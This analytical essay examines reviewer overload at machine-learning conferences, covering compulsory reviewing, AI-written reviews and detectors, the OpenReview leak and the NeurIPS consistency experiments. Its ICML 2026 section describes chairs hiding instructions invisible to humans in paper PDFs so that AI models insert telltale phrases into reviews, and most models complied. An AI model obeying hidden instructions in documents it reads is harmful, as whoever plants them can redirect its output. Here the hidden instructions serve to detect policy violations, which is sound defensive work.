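Conferences gradually began requiring authors to review. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) describes how NeurIPS, then called NIPS, split its 2016 reviewers into two pools. Area chairs suggested experienced researchers for one, and authors volunteered for the other when they submitted a paper. The organisers wanted to enlarge the committee without forcing anyone to review. In 2025, EMNLP, a conference on language processing, required every eligible author to be available to review, barring extreme circumstances such as parental leave.

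ICLR requires one author per paper to review at least three papers, or at least six if that person is on three or more submissions, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Papers with no qualified author are exempt. A submission normally receives four reviews, so an author who submits one paper and reviews three does fewer reviews than the submission receives. The minimum is six whether an author is on three submissions or twenty. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author was on 42 papers, according to figures in Zhong (2026), *Want Better ML Reviews?*, and those papers needed 168 reviews at four per paper. Co-authors can make up some of the difference, but the minimum does not guarantee that they will. People who review more than required have to do the rest.

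Even if every reviewer has the same number of papers, the number of experienced reviewers per paper can fall. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers, needs 4,000 reviews and has 500 experienced reviewers who can each manage four. They write 2,000 reviews, or two per paper, and the chairs draft 500 less experienced authors to write the other 2,000, also four each. If submissions then double, the chairs can draft another 1,000 authors and keep every load at four, but each paper gets only one review from an experienced person instead of two. The numbers of reviews per person and per paper have not changed, so those figures alone would not show the drop.

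Requiring authors to review may have brought less expert reviewers into ICLR. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found that the conference has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021 while its submissions multiplied, partly by drafting authors as reviewers from 2025. Since 2019, reviewers' average confidence in their own reviews has fallen from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. But the average was already down to 3.63 by the 2023 conference, so compulsory reviewing cannot have caused most of the fall, and Gan does not treat the result as causal. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of expertise, because inexperienced reviewers may not realise what they have missed.

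Zhong calls universal compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison". Zhong argues that many authors contributed only a specialised part of the paper that made them eligible, and so cannot judge general machine-learning submissions, while others know they have no time but are not allowed to decline. They will do the minimum that protects their own papers. Zhong offers this as a suspicion and has no data comparing drafted reviewers with volunteers. Zhong also accepts the objection that the system would collapse if everyone could opt out freely.

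Astronomers have tried a similar approach. Applicants for observing time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, now review one another's proposals. Previously, expert panels reviewed them, and each panel member read around 100 proposals per cycle. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) concludes that the change spread the work among more people without reducing the total, and that applicants now have to review for as long as they keep applying.

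Machine-learning conferences have spread reviewing among many people but still rely on a small group of senior people to oversee it. Area chairs have to notice when a review is wrong, replace missing reviews and settle disagreements, which probably takes longer when more reviewers are new. Counts of reviews per reviewer leave out this work. Anyone who was an area chair at both NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 handled about 25 papers and had roughly 100 reviews to read between the summer of 2025 and the following January. In the lists from 2023 and 2024, about two-fifths of area chairs served at both conferences.

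Senior area chairs have the heaviest load. NeurIPS 2024 had 195 of them for 15,671 papers, or about 80 each. Zhong argues that few can read that many papers and their reviews, so they rely on the scores. At ICLR 2026, each senior area chair oversaw 247 papers, about three times as many.

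## How overloaded reviewers respond

A reviewer with too many papers can spend less time on each, hand part of the work to AI, or stop reviewing. Researchers have measured AI use in some detail. The evidence on effort comes mostly from surveys and interviews, and nobody has measured how many experienced reviewers have left machine-learning conferences.

### Spending less effort

The most detailed survey of reviewers' workload comes from software engineering. Of the 120 researchers who answered *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, 80 rated their review load over the past year as high or very high, and four rated it low. From a list of things that kept them from writing better reviews, they most often picked a high workload and too many urgent tasks (110), followed by papers too far from their expertise (64) and weak incentives (51). The workload answer covers teaching,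 grant-writing and all their other work as well as reviewing, so it doesn't show that reviewing alone overloaded these people.

Only one survey respondent rated their own reviews as low quality, while 82 said that other reviewers' reports on the same papers were often shallow or very short, and 27 complained that other reviewers were late. People who answer a survey about reviewing are probably more careful reviewers than average, and they may also overrate their own work. The survey was done only once, so it can show that people feel overloaded but not that their effort has fallen over time.

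The best interviews are with organisers. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs from AI and human-computer interaction conferences in late 2025. All 14 said peer review was already under strain before AI tools arrived, with a small pool of reviewers taking on more and more papers. One said that committee members at a single conference had 8 to 15 reviews each. A postdoctoral researcher described a steep rise in review requests that seniority alone could not explain. The team also analysed 448 social-media posts, which mentioned workload much less often than rules and enforcement. That may be because every search term paired AI with peer review, which would mostly find arguments about AI.

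Neither study used a burnout questionnaire or followed the same people over time. The studies support the claim that many reviewers feel overloaded and give some reason to suspect fatigue, but they are not evidence of burnout.

Some reviewers keep up by working longer. ASE, a large software-engineering conference, more than doubled its committee between 2020 and 2025, yet the average load rose from 8.3 to 10.5 papers per member, according to *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that reviewing can spill into weekends and late evenings. Reviewers who work these hours lose free time, but their reviews may look no different.

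The most specific report of reviewer fatigue in machine learning comes from the program chairs of NeurIPS 2025. They noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a back-and-forth with authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private discussion with the area chair. The chairs concluded that authors' persistent arguing is now wearing reviewers out.

The chairs' explanation is plausible, because an author who sees a higher score has less reason to keep writing, and only the area chair sees the reviewer's real opinion. But the chairs didn't say how often this happened, and a reviewer with plenty of time might do the same to avoid a quarrel. NeurIPS could test the explanation by checking whether reviewers do this more often when they have more papers or when authors write more. If the chairs are right, counting papers understates the work, since two reviewers with five papers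 each may have very different amounts of correspondence.

Other reviewers don't reply. In its account of the 2026 cycle, ICLR says area chairs have often had to handle papers on which one or more reviewers took no part in the discussion, but it gives no figures.

Most reviewers still deliver their reviews. Dudík and colleagues, who ran an experiment and a survey at ICML 2026, report that the conference collected 90,822 reviews for the 23,918 papers in its main track. That is 3.8 reviews per paper, about 5% short of the four that ICML planned, and some of the gap must come from papers that left the process early. Area chairs brought in 486 extra reviewers during the review period, about 3% of all reviewers, to cover particular papers. Late and missing reviews are therefore a minor problem at ICML. Many of these reviewers had papers of their own at stake, though, so their delivering on time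 is weak evidence of how willing they were.

A conference that can't get enough work from its reviewers can ask for fewer reviews per paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, November 2026) estimated that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years. Giving each paper as many reviews as in 2026 would have taken about 50 more. If every review takes about the same time, papers received roughly four-fifths as many reviews as the year before, or a little over three each instead of four. It is unclear whether the chairs planned this or reviewers failed to deliver.

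Less effort does not necessarily lead to worse reviews. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent fall in median review quality at the major AI conferences.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Reviewers began using AI well before the recent surge in submissions. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of reviews at four conferences in 2023 and 2024 with samples of expert-written and AI-generated text. It estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text. The method estimates the share of AI text across a whole conference and doesn't identify individual reviews.

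The best-known figure is for ICLR 2026. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews, or about 16,000 (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). More than half showed some sign of AI use. Pangram ran its detector on every review, which ICLR makes public, after the computer scientist Graham Neubig received some reviews that seemed AI-written and asked for help on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which summarises a news story in *Nature*.

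Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but independent tests suggest that its detector is good at identifying reviews written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used 3,499 reviews written before 2018, when modern AI models weren't available, and had several models polish them and write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and labelled none of the unaltered human reviews as AI-written. It labelled 3.1% of the AI-polished human reviews as AI-written. Pangram may have seen some of the old reviews in training, which would make the test too easy.

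That error rate can account for only a small part of the 21%. Suppose the worst case, in which every reviewer who wrote their own review also had AI polish it. If x is the true share of fully AI-written reviews, then

0.983x + 0.031(1 − x) = 0.21

which gives x ≈ 0.19. Polishing mistakes alone would bring the estimate down by about two percentage points.

A bigger uncertainty is how to classify the many reviews that fall between AI polishing and full AI generation. Some reviewers read the paper, write rough notes and have AI turn them into a review. Others ask AI to improve their draft but also give it the whole paper, and it adds points of its own. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled polished reviews as AI-written significantly more often when the reviewer had uploaded the paper or had not told the model to keep the content unchanged. They conclude that the 21% probably includes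 reviews with real human input. This matters for judging how reviewers respond to overload, because a reviewer who read the paper and wrote notes has done most of the job, unlike one who only uploaded the file.

A second detector puts far more reviews in that middle ground. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its results with those of Pangram's method on about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Human review refined by AI | Human only |
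|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's method | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. Both detectors classified more than half of the reviews as involving AI, but their estimates of how much it contributed differ.

The one check on real ICLR reviews supports Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search of 159,775 author comments found 58 complaints that AI had written a particular review. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-written and two as fully human. Authors often cited hard evidence, such as references that don't exist, and one reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT. But Pangram put its results online on 18 November 2025, while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers, so some authors may have looked up their reviews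 before complaining. The check also covers only reviews bad enough to provoke a complaint.

AI probably wrote between 5% and 20% of ICLR 2026's reviews with little human input, and reviewers probably used it in some way for most of the rest. Not all of this use broke the rules, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

The ICLR chairs used AI detectors only to flag suspicious reviews, because they did not trust the detectors enough to punish anyone based on their results alone. Area chairs then had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before the conference would act. This creates work for senior people. One interviewee told Chakravorti and colleagues that conferences now instruct senior reviewers to check whether other people's reviews are AI-generated, as well as whether they are thorough and polite.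 AI-written reviews are usually very polite, so the politeness check is unlikely to catch them.

### The ICML 2026 ban

ICML 2026 offers much better evidence, because it banned AI for some reviewers and could catch violations without guessing from writing style. Its conservative policy prohibited any use of AI, while its permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their writing but not to judge the work. The chairs did not assign the conservative policy to anyone who had asked for the permissive one.

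In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the chairs describe how they checked for AI-written reviews. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling AI models to include both phrases in the review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person checked by hand every review that contained both phrases. The chairs put the chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 1 in 10,000.

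ICML caught 506 reviewers using AI in 795 reviews after they had agreed not to. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The chairs said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews.

The method finds only careless violations, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes in the answer nearly unchanged. People also knew about the hidden instructions for almost the whole review period, so anyone who followed the news could have removed them.

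Survey responses and text detection suggest that far more people broke the rule than ICML caught. Dudík and colleagues received 1,486 survey responses from reviewers and chairs, about 7% of the people who had served. Among reviewers who had been under the ban, 165 of 732 (22.5%) said they had used AI anyway. The survey left out the people ICML had caught and over-represented award-winning reviewers, so the true share could well be higher. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram's detector classified only 52% as fully human-written.

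The two groups overlap, so the number of rule-breakers can be estimated. About 11,000 reviewers were barred from using AI. If 22.5% of those ICML didn't catch had used it, nearly 2,900 reviewers broke the rule, and the chairs caught 506 of them, or about one in six. This assumes that reviewers who answered the survey behaved like those who didn't.

Catching rule-breakers also added to the load. ICML deleted the flagged reviews, along with every review by the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of theirs, and area chairs may have had to find replacements. The chairs warned that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding. Other reviewers had already finished reviewing some of the 497 papers that ICML rejected.

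Area chairs use AI too. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used it, mostly to polish their writing or to combine several reviews into one summary. ICML had given them no specific guidance.

### How far load explains AI use

The ICML survey asked reviewers who had used AI whether any of that use might have been inappropriate, and 527 wrote an answer. Those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use commonly cited too many reviews, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". When respondents suggested how conferences could encourage responsible AI use, the structural change they proposed most often was to give each reviewer fewer papers and match them better. Dudík and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, and people explaining why they broke a rule have an incentive to pick a sympathetic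 one.

The pattern of violations also fits reviewers running out of time. The 506 reviewers whom ICML caught averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each, while the typical reviewer wrote about five. Someone who had pasted AI text into all five would usually have been flagged about four times, given how often the models followed the hidden instruction. Most of those caught therefore seem to have done it for only one or two papers. But a reviewer given a paper on an unfamiliar topic would do the same, and some may have edited the telltale phrases out of their other reviews.

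The timing of reviews also suggests this. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* reports Liang and colleagues' finding that reviewers with low confidence who submitted close to the deadline used AI more. However, reviewers may submit late because they are disorganised rather than overloaded.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers' use of AI depends on more than load. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers who had said they would accept either policy to the ban or the permissive policy. It did this after assigning papers, so the two groups should have had the same load on average. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, so the rule alone changed what many reviewers did. Among 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% gave the rules as a reason.

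Of the 120 software-engineering researchers, who averaged between 25 and 32 reviews a year, 70 said they didn't use AI for reviewing at all. Most of the rest said they used it to improve the wording or soften the tone, and one had it write a full draft. At ICML, by contrast, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used AI. The two groups differ in much more than load, since most of the software-engineering researchers had tenure and many years' experience, and most publishers' rules forbid them to upload papers to public AI services. Even so, the comparison suggests that a heavy load isn't enough to make people hand their reviews to AI.

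The convenience of AI appeals to reviewers with two papers as well as to those with six. In the ICML survey, 76% of the reviewers who had used AI said it reduced the time they spent, and two-thirds said reviewing took less effort. AI may even make people willing to take on more reviews. Writing about academic journals in *Who should still peer-review, for whom, and with what tools?*, Haubrock (2026) claims that some researchers accept invitations and rely heavily on AI because extra reviews look good on their public profiles, but offers no data for this.

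Weak enforcement probably contributes too. If ICML caught only about one rule-breaker in six in a year when it set a trap, reviewers at conferences without one could reasonably expect not to be caught.

A direct test would compare AI use among reviewers with light and heavy loads at the same conference, ideally after assigning the loads at random. Dudík and colleagues looked for differences by award, career stage, reviewing experience and years spent working in English, but not by load. ICLR could run a rough version of the direct test with data it already has. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable guess is that lighter loads would reduce AI use but not end it.

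### Leaving

Most evidence on refusals comes from journals, which invite reviewers one paper at a time. In the software-engineering survey, 39 of the 120 researchers had turned down three to five journal requests in the past year, and 34 had turned down six to ten. They refused conferences less often, typically once or twice. Of the 26 who had declined three to five conference invitations, 21 (81%) had tenure, compared with 68% of the whole sample. Tenured researchers probably receive more invitations, so this difference is weak evidence that they are less willing to review.

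One survey respondent planned to refuse reviews in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating, and expected others to do the same. The survey was open only to people who had reviewed a paper in the previous 12 months, so it could not have counted those who had already stopped.

Journal editors and authors describe similar problems. Moreno (2026), in *Peer Review at Capacity*, describes sending more and more invitations to get one suitable report and repeatedly asking the same few dependable colleagues. In December, Turner (2026) reported in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* that a journal had turned away a paper without review because it had more submissions than its reviewers could handle. Turner had reviewed 13 papers for a single journal in six months and was also turning down more requests than ever.

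Turner's case shows why a rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are leaving. Suppose someone reviews ten papers a year. If they receive 20 invitations, they refuse half of them, and if they receive 40, they refuse three-quarters, but they do the same amount of reviewing in both cases.

Refusal rates would be even less informative at machine-learning conferences, because authors who submit papers usually have to review. Someone who wants to stop reviewing must either stop submitting or rely on a co-author to review instead. Reviewers can also stay on the list and do the minimum, which a refusal rate would not capture.

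Nobody has tested the claim that experienced reviewers are leaving machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS reported how many people served in 2025, and ICML did so for 2026, but neither reported how many had served the year before. Even a retention figure would need careful interpretation, because some of the people missing from a new list of reviewers will not have been invited, and others will have become area chairs and be doing more work than before.

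Several interviewees in *Beyond Detection* said that experienced reviewers are hard to find. One said conferences now turn to first-year doctoral students, who used to review under a supervisor's guidance and now often do so without it. That could happen because senior people have left, but it would happen anyway in a field growing this fast. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is an extreme case. Its submissions roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for 2026, and its program committee tripled to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Even if the whole previous committee had returned, it would have made up only a third of the new one, so the average reviewer would still have become less experienced.

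To tell the two apart, a conference would need to track individual reviewers. It could take everyone who reviewed in 2022 and already had, say, five years' experience, and count how many still served in any role in each later year. It would also have to record whether those who dropped out had refused, had not been invited or had stopped submitting papers. OpenReview already holds much of this data.

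Morale may matter more than these counts suggest, because it affects reviewers who stay. Respondents to the ICML survey wanted better rewards so that reviewing would feel less "like an unpaid tax on doing research". In the software-engineering survey, only three people wrote that AI-generated, low-quality or uninteresting papers had demotivated them, but this was not a listed answer, so they raised it themselves. Their answers are some of the little direct evidence that weak submissions affect reviewers' motivation as well as their workload.

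### Harassment after the OpenReview leak

Reviewers can write frankly because authors don't know who they are. The OpenReview leak removed that protection at ICLR. The organisers learned of the flaw on 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. But someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total by ICLR's count, and the data were circulating online. Early the next morning the organisers found that one person had named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments.

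ICLR investigated and found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers of the papers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers also received reports that people may have known about the flaw since 11 November, so some of this could have happened throughout the discussion period. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names widely and said it would reject the papers of anyone who tried to collude.

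The organisers' response to the leak created more work. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that this would add an unreasonable load and disrupt other conferences. Instead they changed the area chairs, so nobody who had seen the leaked names would know whom to pressure. They also reset the reviews, and reviewers who had revised theirs after reading the authors' answers lost those changes. The new area chairs had to judge papers whose discussions they had not followed, though their deadline was extended to 6 January and they could call in emergency help.

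Reviewers with heavier loads were more exposed by the leak, though load did not cause it. Someone who had reviewed six papers might now be known by name to six groups of authors, some of whom had just received a rejection recommendation. This risk could put off people who would otherwise be happy to review. ICLR's account doesn't include the number of reviewers contacted by third parties, and nobody has published data on whether the people whose names leaked were less likely to review again.

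## How overload affects reviews and decisions

Conferences use reviews to choose papers, and authors use them to improve their work. Overload could damage either use without damaging the other. For example, a one-sentence review that points out a false lemma can lead to a correct rejection but teach the author very little, and a review with many sensible suggestions can still give the wrong score. The evidence on decisions comes mostly from two experiments at NeurIPS, and the evidence on comments comes mostly from automated measurements of published reviews.

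### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

A conference can check whether different reviewers would have reached the same decision on a paper, though it can't check that decision against the paper's true merit. Cortes and Lawrence did this as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, divided the reviewers into two committees and had both committees review those papers. Of these, 166 completed the process.

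| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, so the real committees did only slightly better than chance. The estimate of half is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64%.

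Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale as chairs of NeurIPS 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They duplicated 10% of the 9,122 submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, without telling them about the other copy. When reviews were released, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. These figures count 118 papers withdrawn after the reviews came out as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

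Many of these disagreements were close calls. The 23.0% falls to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance by one area chair counts as agreeing with a rejection by the other committee, and a borderline rejection counts as agreeing with an acceptance. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

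The chairs then showed the area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. Respondents said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Overload would most plausibly cause more disagreements of this kind, because checking a proof takes hours, unlike deciding whether a result is exciting.

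In the 2021 design, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and for 50 papers they replied only to that copy. This may have skewed the comparison.

### What a correlation of 0.55 means

In 2014, the average scores that the two committees gave to the same paper had a correlation of 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that one committee's score predicted the other's exactly, and 0 that it gave no information. If a committee's average score is the sum of something any committee would see in the paper and something that depends on which reviewers it drew, then 55% of the variation in average scores comes from the paper and 45% is review noise.

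This allows a rough estimate of how a paper would fare with a second committee. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean, a paper that gets a score of z from the first committee will on average get 0.55z from the second, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.84. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that each committee accepts its top quarter of papers, those scoring above 0.67.

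| Paper's rank with one committee | Chance that the other committee accepts it |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 77% |
| Top 5% | 61% |
| Top 10% | 51% |
| On the acceptance line (top 25%) | 36% |
| Exactly in the middle | 21% |
| Bottom 10% | 5% |

A paper that scores exactly at the acceptance threshold with one committee has about a one-in-three chance of acceptance by another. The chance is below one-half because a score that far above average usually reflects some luck that is unlikely to recur. A paper with an average score still has about a one-in-five chance, while one near the bottom has little chance with either committee. The assumptions behind these estimates are crude, since area chairs don't simply follow the scores, but they predict that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and share 51% of their acceptances, very close to the 2014 results.

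Individual reviews are noisier still. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, and estimated that half of the remaining variation in a single reviewer's scores was that person's own opinion. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but a single review and an average of three are not comparable. If two individual reviews of a paper have a correlation of r, the averages of two sets of k reviews should have a correlation of

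k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three reviews with r = 0.5 would give 0.75, well above the committees' 0.55. A value of 0.55 implies an r of only 0.29, so less than a third of the variation in a single score reflects something that an independent reviewer would also see.

The gap may come from reviewers of the same paper reading each other's reviews and moving closer together, which a statistical model then wrongly counts as a property of the paper. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) raises this problem with a similar model and cites a finding that disagreement among ICLR reviewers falls by 9–10% after authors reply. The 2021 experiment suggests that this convergence does little to improve accuracy. The correlation between the two committees was 0.575 before the weeks of replies and discussion and 0.586 afterwards.

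Two committees can also agree and be wrong, as they would if both accepted the papers with the most references, an example from Cortes and Lawrence. As a rough check on correctness, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers about seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations partly reflect fashion and publicity, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

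### Whether decisions have become noisier

Both experiments took place before the recent surge in submissions, so they provide a baseline but no evidence of its effects. They also show that a moderate load is enough to produce this much noise. In 2014, most NeurIPS reviewers had four papers and none had more than five, a load similar to the average of 4.2 at ICLR 2026.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become noisier. But the 2014 sample was small, so the true change in disagreement could be anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about four.

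Disagreement is also an insensitive measure of review quality. Suppose reviewers became much more careless and the correlation between individual reviews fell by nearly a third, from 0.29 to 0.20. With three reviews per paper, the share of differing decisions would rise only from about 25% to 28%. An experiment on a few hundred papers could easily miss that increase, although authors and area chairs might notice the worse reviews.

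Nobody has run such an experiment since 2021. Huang instead estimated the trend at ICLR from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, while annual submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. Huang estimated how much reviewers of the same paper differ, simulated two committees for each paper, and counted how often they reached different decisions. The table gives the estimates for three of the nine years.

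| Conference | Two reviewers per paper | Three reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | 23.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ICLR 2021 | 28.1% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30.3% | 26.7% | 24.2% |

With the number of reviewers held fixed, disagreement rose by a little over half a percentage point a year. Huang attributes about two-thirds of that rise to withdrawals rather than worse reviewing. The 2017 data contain no withdrawn papers, but by 2025 authors were withdrawing a quarter of submissions, mostly ones with low scores. These withdrawals remove easy rejections and leave a higher proportion of close calls. When the withdrawn papers are included, the rise shrinks to 0.2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ICLR also went from three reviews per paper to four in 2021, which offset some of the increase.

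Huang's estimates are probably too low. For NeurIPS 2021, the method predicted that committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, and the actual figure was 26.6%. The trend is also based on nine yearly values, and the data end before the 68% jump in ICLR's submissions for 2026. Huang's study therefore makes a large deterioration before 2025 unlikely, but it can't show whether reviewing has become noisier since.

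Overload worsens decisions most clearly by reducing the number of reviews each paper gets, as the table also shows. If each paper in 2025 had received three reviews instead of four, a rerun of the review process would have changed the decision on about 25 more papers in every thousand. ICLR 2027 appears to have made roughly this change. The effect comes from averaging fewer reviews, so it would occur even if the remaining reviewers were as careful as before.

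Area chairs can correct some of the reviewers' mistakes. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected some papers with high scores because area chairs had found evidence of serious problems that the reviewers had missed. Area chairs also argued successfully for papers that the reviewers disliked. These corrections depend on area chairs having time to read the papers. The NeurIPS chairs think some noise came from the inexperience of new recruits and some from a change in how papers were assigned, which has little to do with load. Because they worried about groups of authors colluding to review one another's papers, they relied less on reviewers' bids and more on automatic matching.

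### Whether the comments have become worse

Many people believe that reviews are getting worse. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), which proposes a statistical method for improving review scores, treats the decline as an established fact and attributes it to the growing number of submissions. Zhong considers it "almost predictable" that reviewers under pressure will give each paper less attention and that reviews will vary more.

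In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the belief that peer review is getting worse, using reviews from ICLR (2018–2025), NeurIPS (2021–2025) and ACL Rolling Review (2022, 2024 and 2025). They defined a good review as one that has substance, gives authors something to act on and ties its claims to the paper. They measured each quality in two ways, one using a language model and one simpler.

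| Quality | Measure using a language model | Simpler measure | Typical review (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Number of separate points | Length in characters | 11 points; about 2,500 characters |
| Actionability | How easily authors could act on each criticism, up to 5 | Number of explicit requests | 2.5; 4 requests |
| Grounding | How closely each criticism refers to specific parts of the paper, up to 5 | Number of references to sections, figures, lines and so on | 3.0; 2 references |

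The team sampled 1,000 reviews from each venue and year, except for ACL Rolling Review in 2022, which had fewer, so they used them all. Review forms have changed over time, so a language model rewrote every review as a list of points. Human raters checked 30 of the rewritten reviews and found nothing invented or left out. The team then put the six measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them with equal weight.

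They found no consistent decline in the median score for review quality. At ICLR it was higher in 2025 than in 2018. At NeurIPS it fell slightly between 2021 and 2024 and recovered in 2025. At ACL Rolling Review it did not change significantly. These changes were at most a few hundredths of a point, on a scale where the typical ICLR review scored about 0.24. The bottom 10% of reviews in each year did not get steadily worse either.

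The score also correlates reasonably well with human ratings. The correlation was 0.6 on 100 reviews from 2023 and 2024 that other researchers had rated. When the team had three people with experience in language research rate the same reviews again under new guidelines, the correlation ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the rater.

If reviews haven't become worse, people may believe they have because there are more authors. Suppose 10% of reviews have always been bad. ICLR's published data contain about 2,800 reviews for 2018 and 34,900 for 2025, so the number of bad reviews would have risen from about 280 to about 3,500. With four reviews per paper, about a third of papers would get at least one bad review. Far more authors could complain about a careless reviewer, even though an individual author's chance of getting one hadn't changed.

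### What the automated measures can miss

None of the six measures checks whether a criticism is true. A reviewer who misunderstands the main theorem but writes five specific requests with line numbers will outscore one who spends a day verifying the proof and briefly reports that it is correct. If overloaded reviewers save time by filling in the form without checking the paper, the measures won't detect it. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that future work measure how a review relates to its paper, how the reviewer reasons, and how feasible the requests are.

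AI use could also hide a decline, because a language model can produce a long review full of requests and references for a reviewer who has hardly read the paper. ICLR used AI to encourage more specific reviews in 2025, the year its score rose. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of the reviews in a large randomised trial received suggestions from the AI tool, and that the revisions that followed made reviews clearer and more informative. Changes to the review form may have had a similar effect. Until 2021, ICLR gave reviewers a single text box. Since 2024, the form has had separate boxes for strengths, weaknesses and questions, which probably prompts people to write more of each.

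The available reviews may also be better than average. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so about 95% of the NeurIPS reviews in the data concern accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review publishes reviews only of accepted papers, and only if both authors and reviewers consent. Kuznetsov and colleagues treat the results for these venues as an upper bound on quality. ICLR publishes all its reviews, but the study leaves out withdrawn papers and so misses reviews of many weaker submissions.

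Gan finds some deterioration in ICLR reviews, reporting that their average length has fallen since a peak in 2022, along with reviewers' confidence. Kuznetsov and colleagues also found that the median ICLR review was shorter in 2024 than in 2023, but it was still longer than in 2018, and a shorter review isn't necessarily worse. Their data end with the 2025 conferences, so they don't cover reviews written under the much heavier loads of 2026.

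### Load, lateness and review quality

None of the studies described here gave reviewers different loads at random and compared their reviews, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

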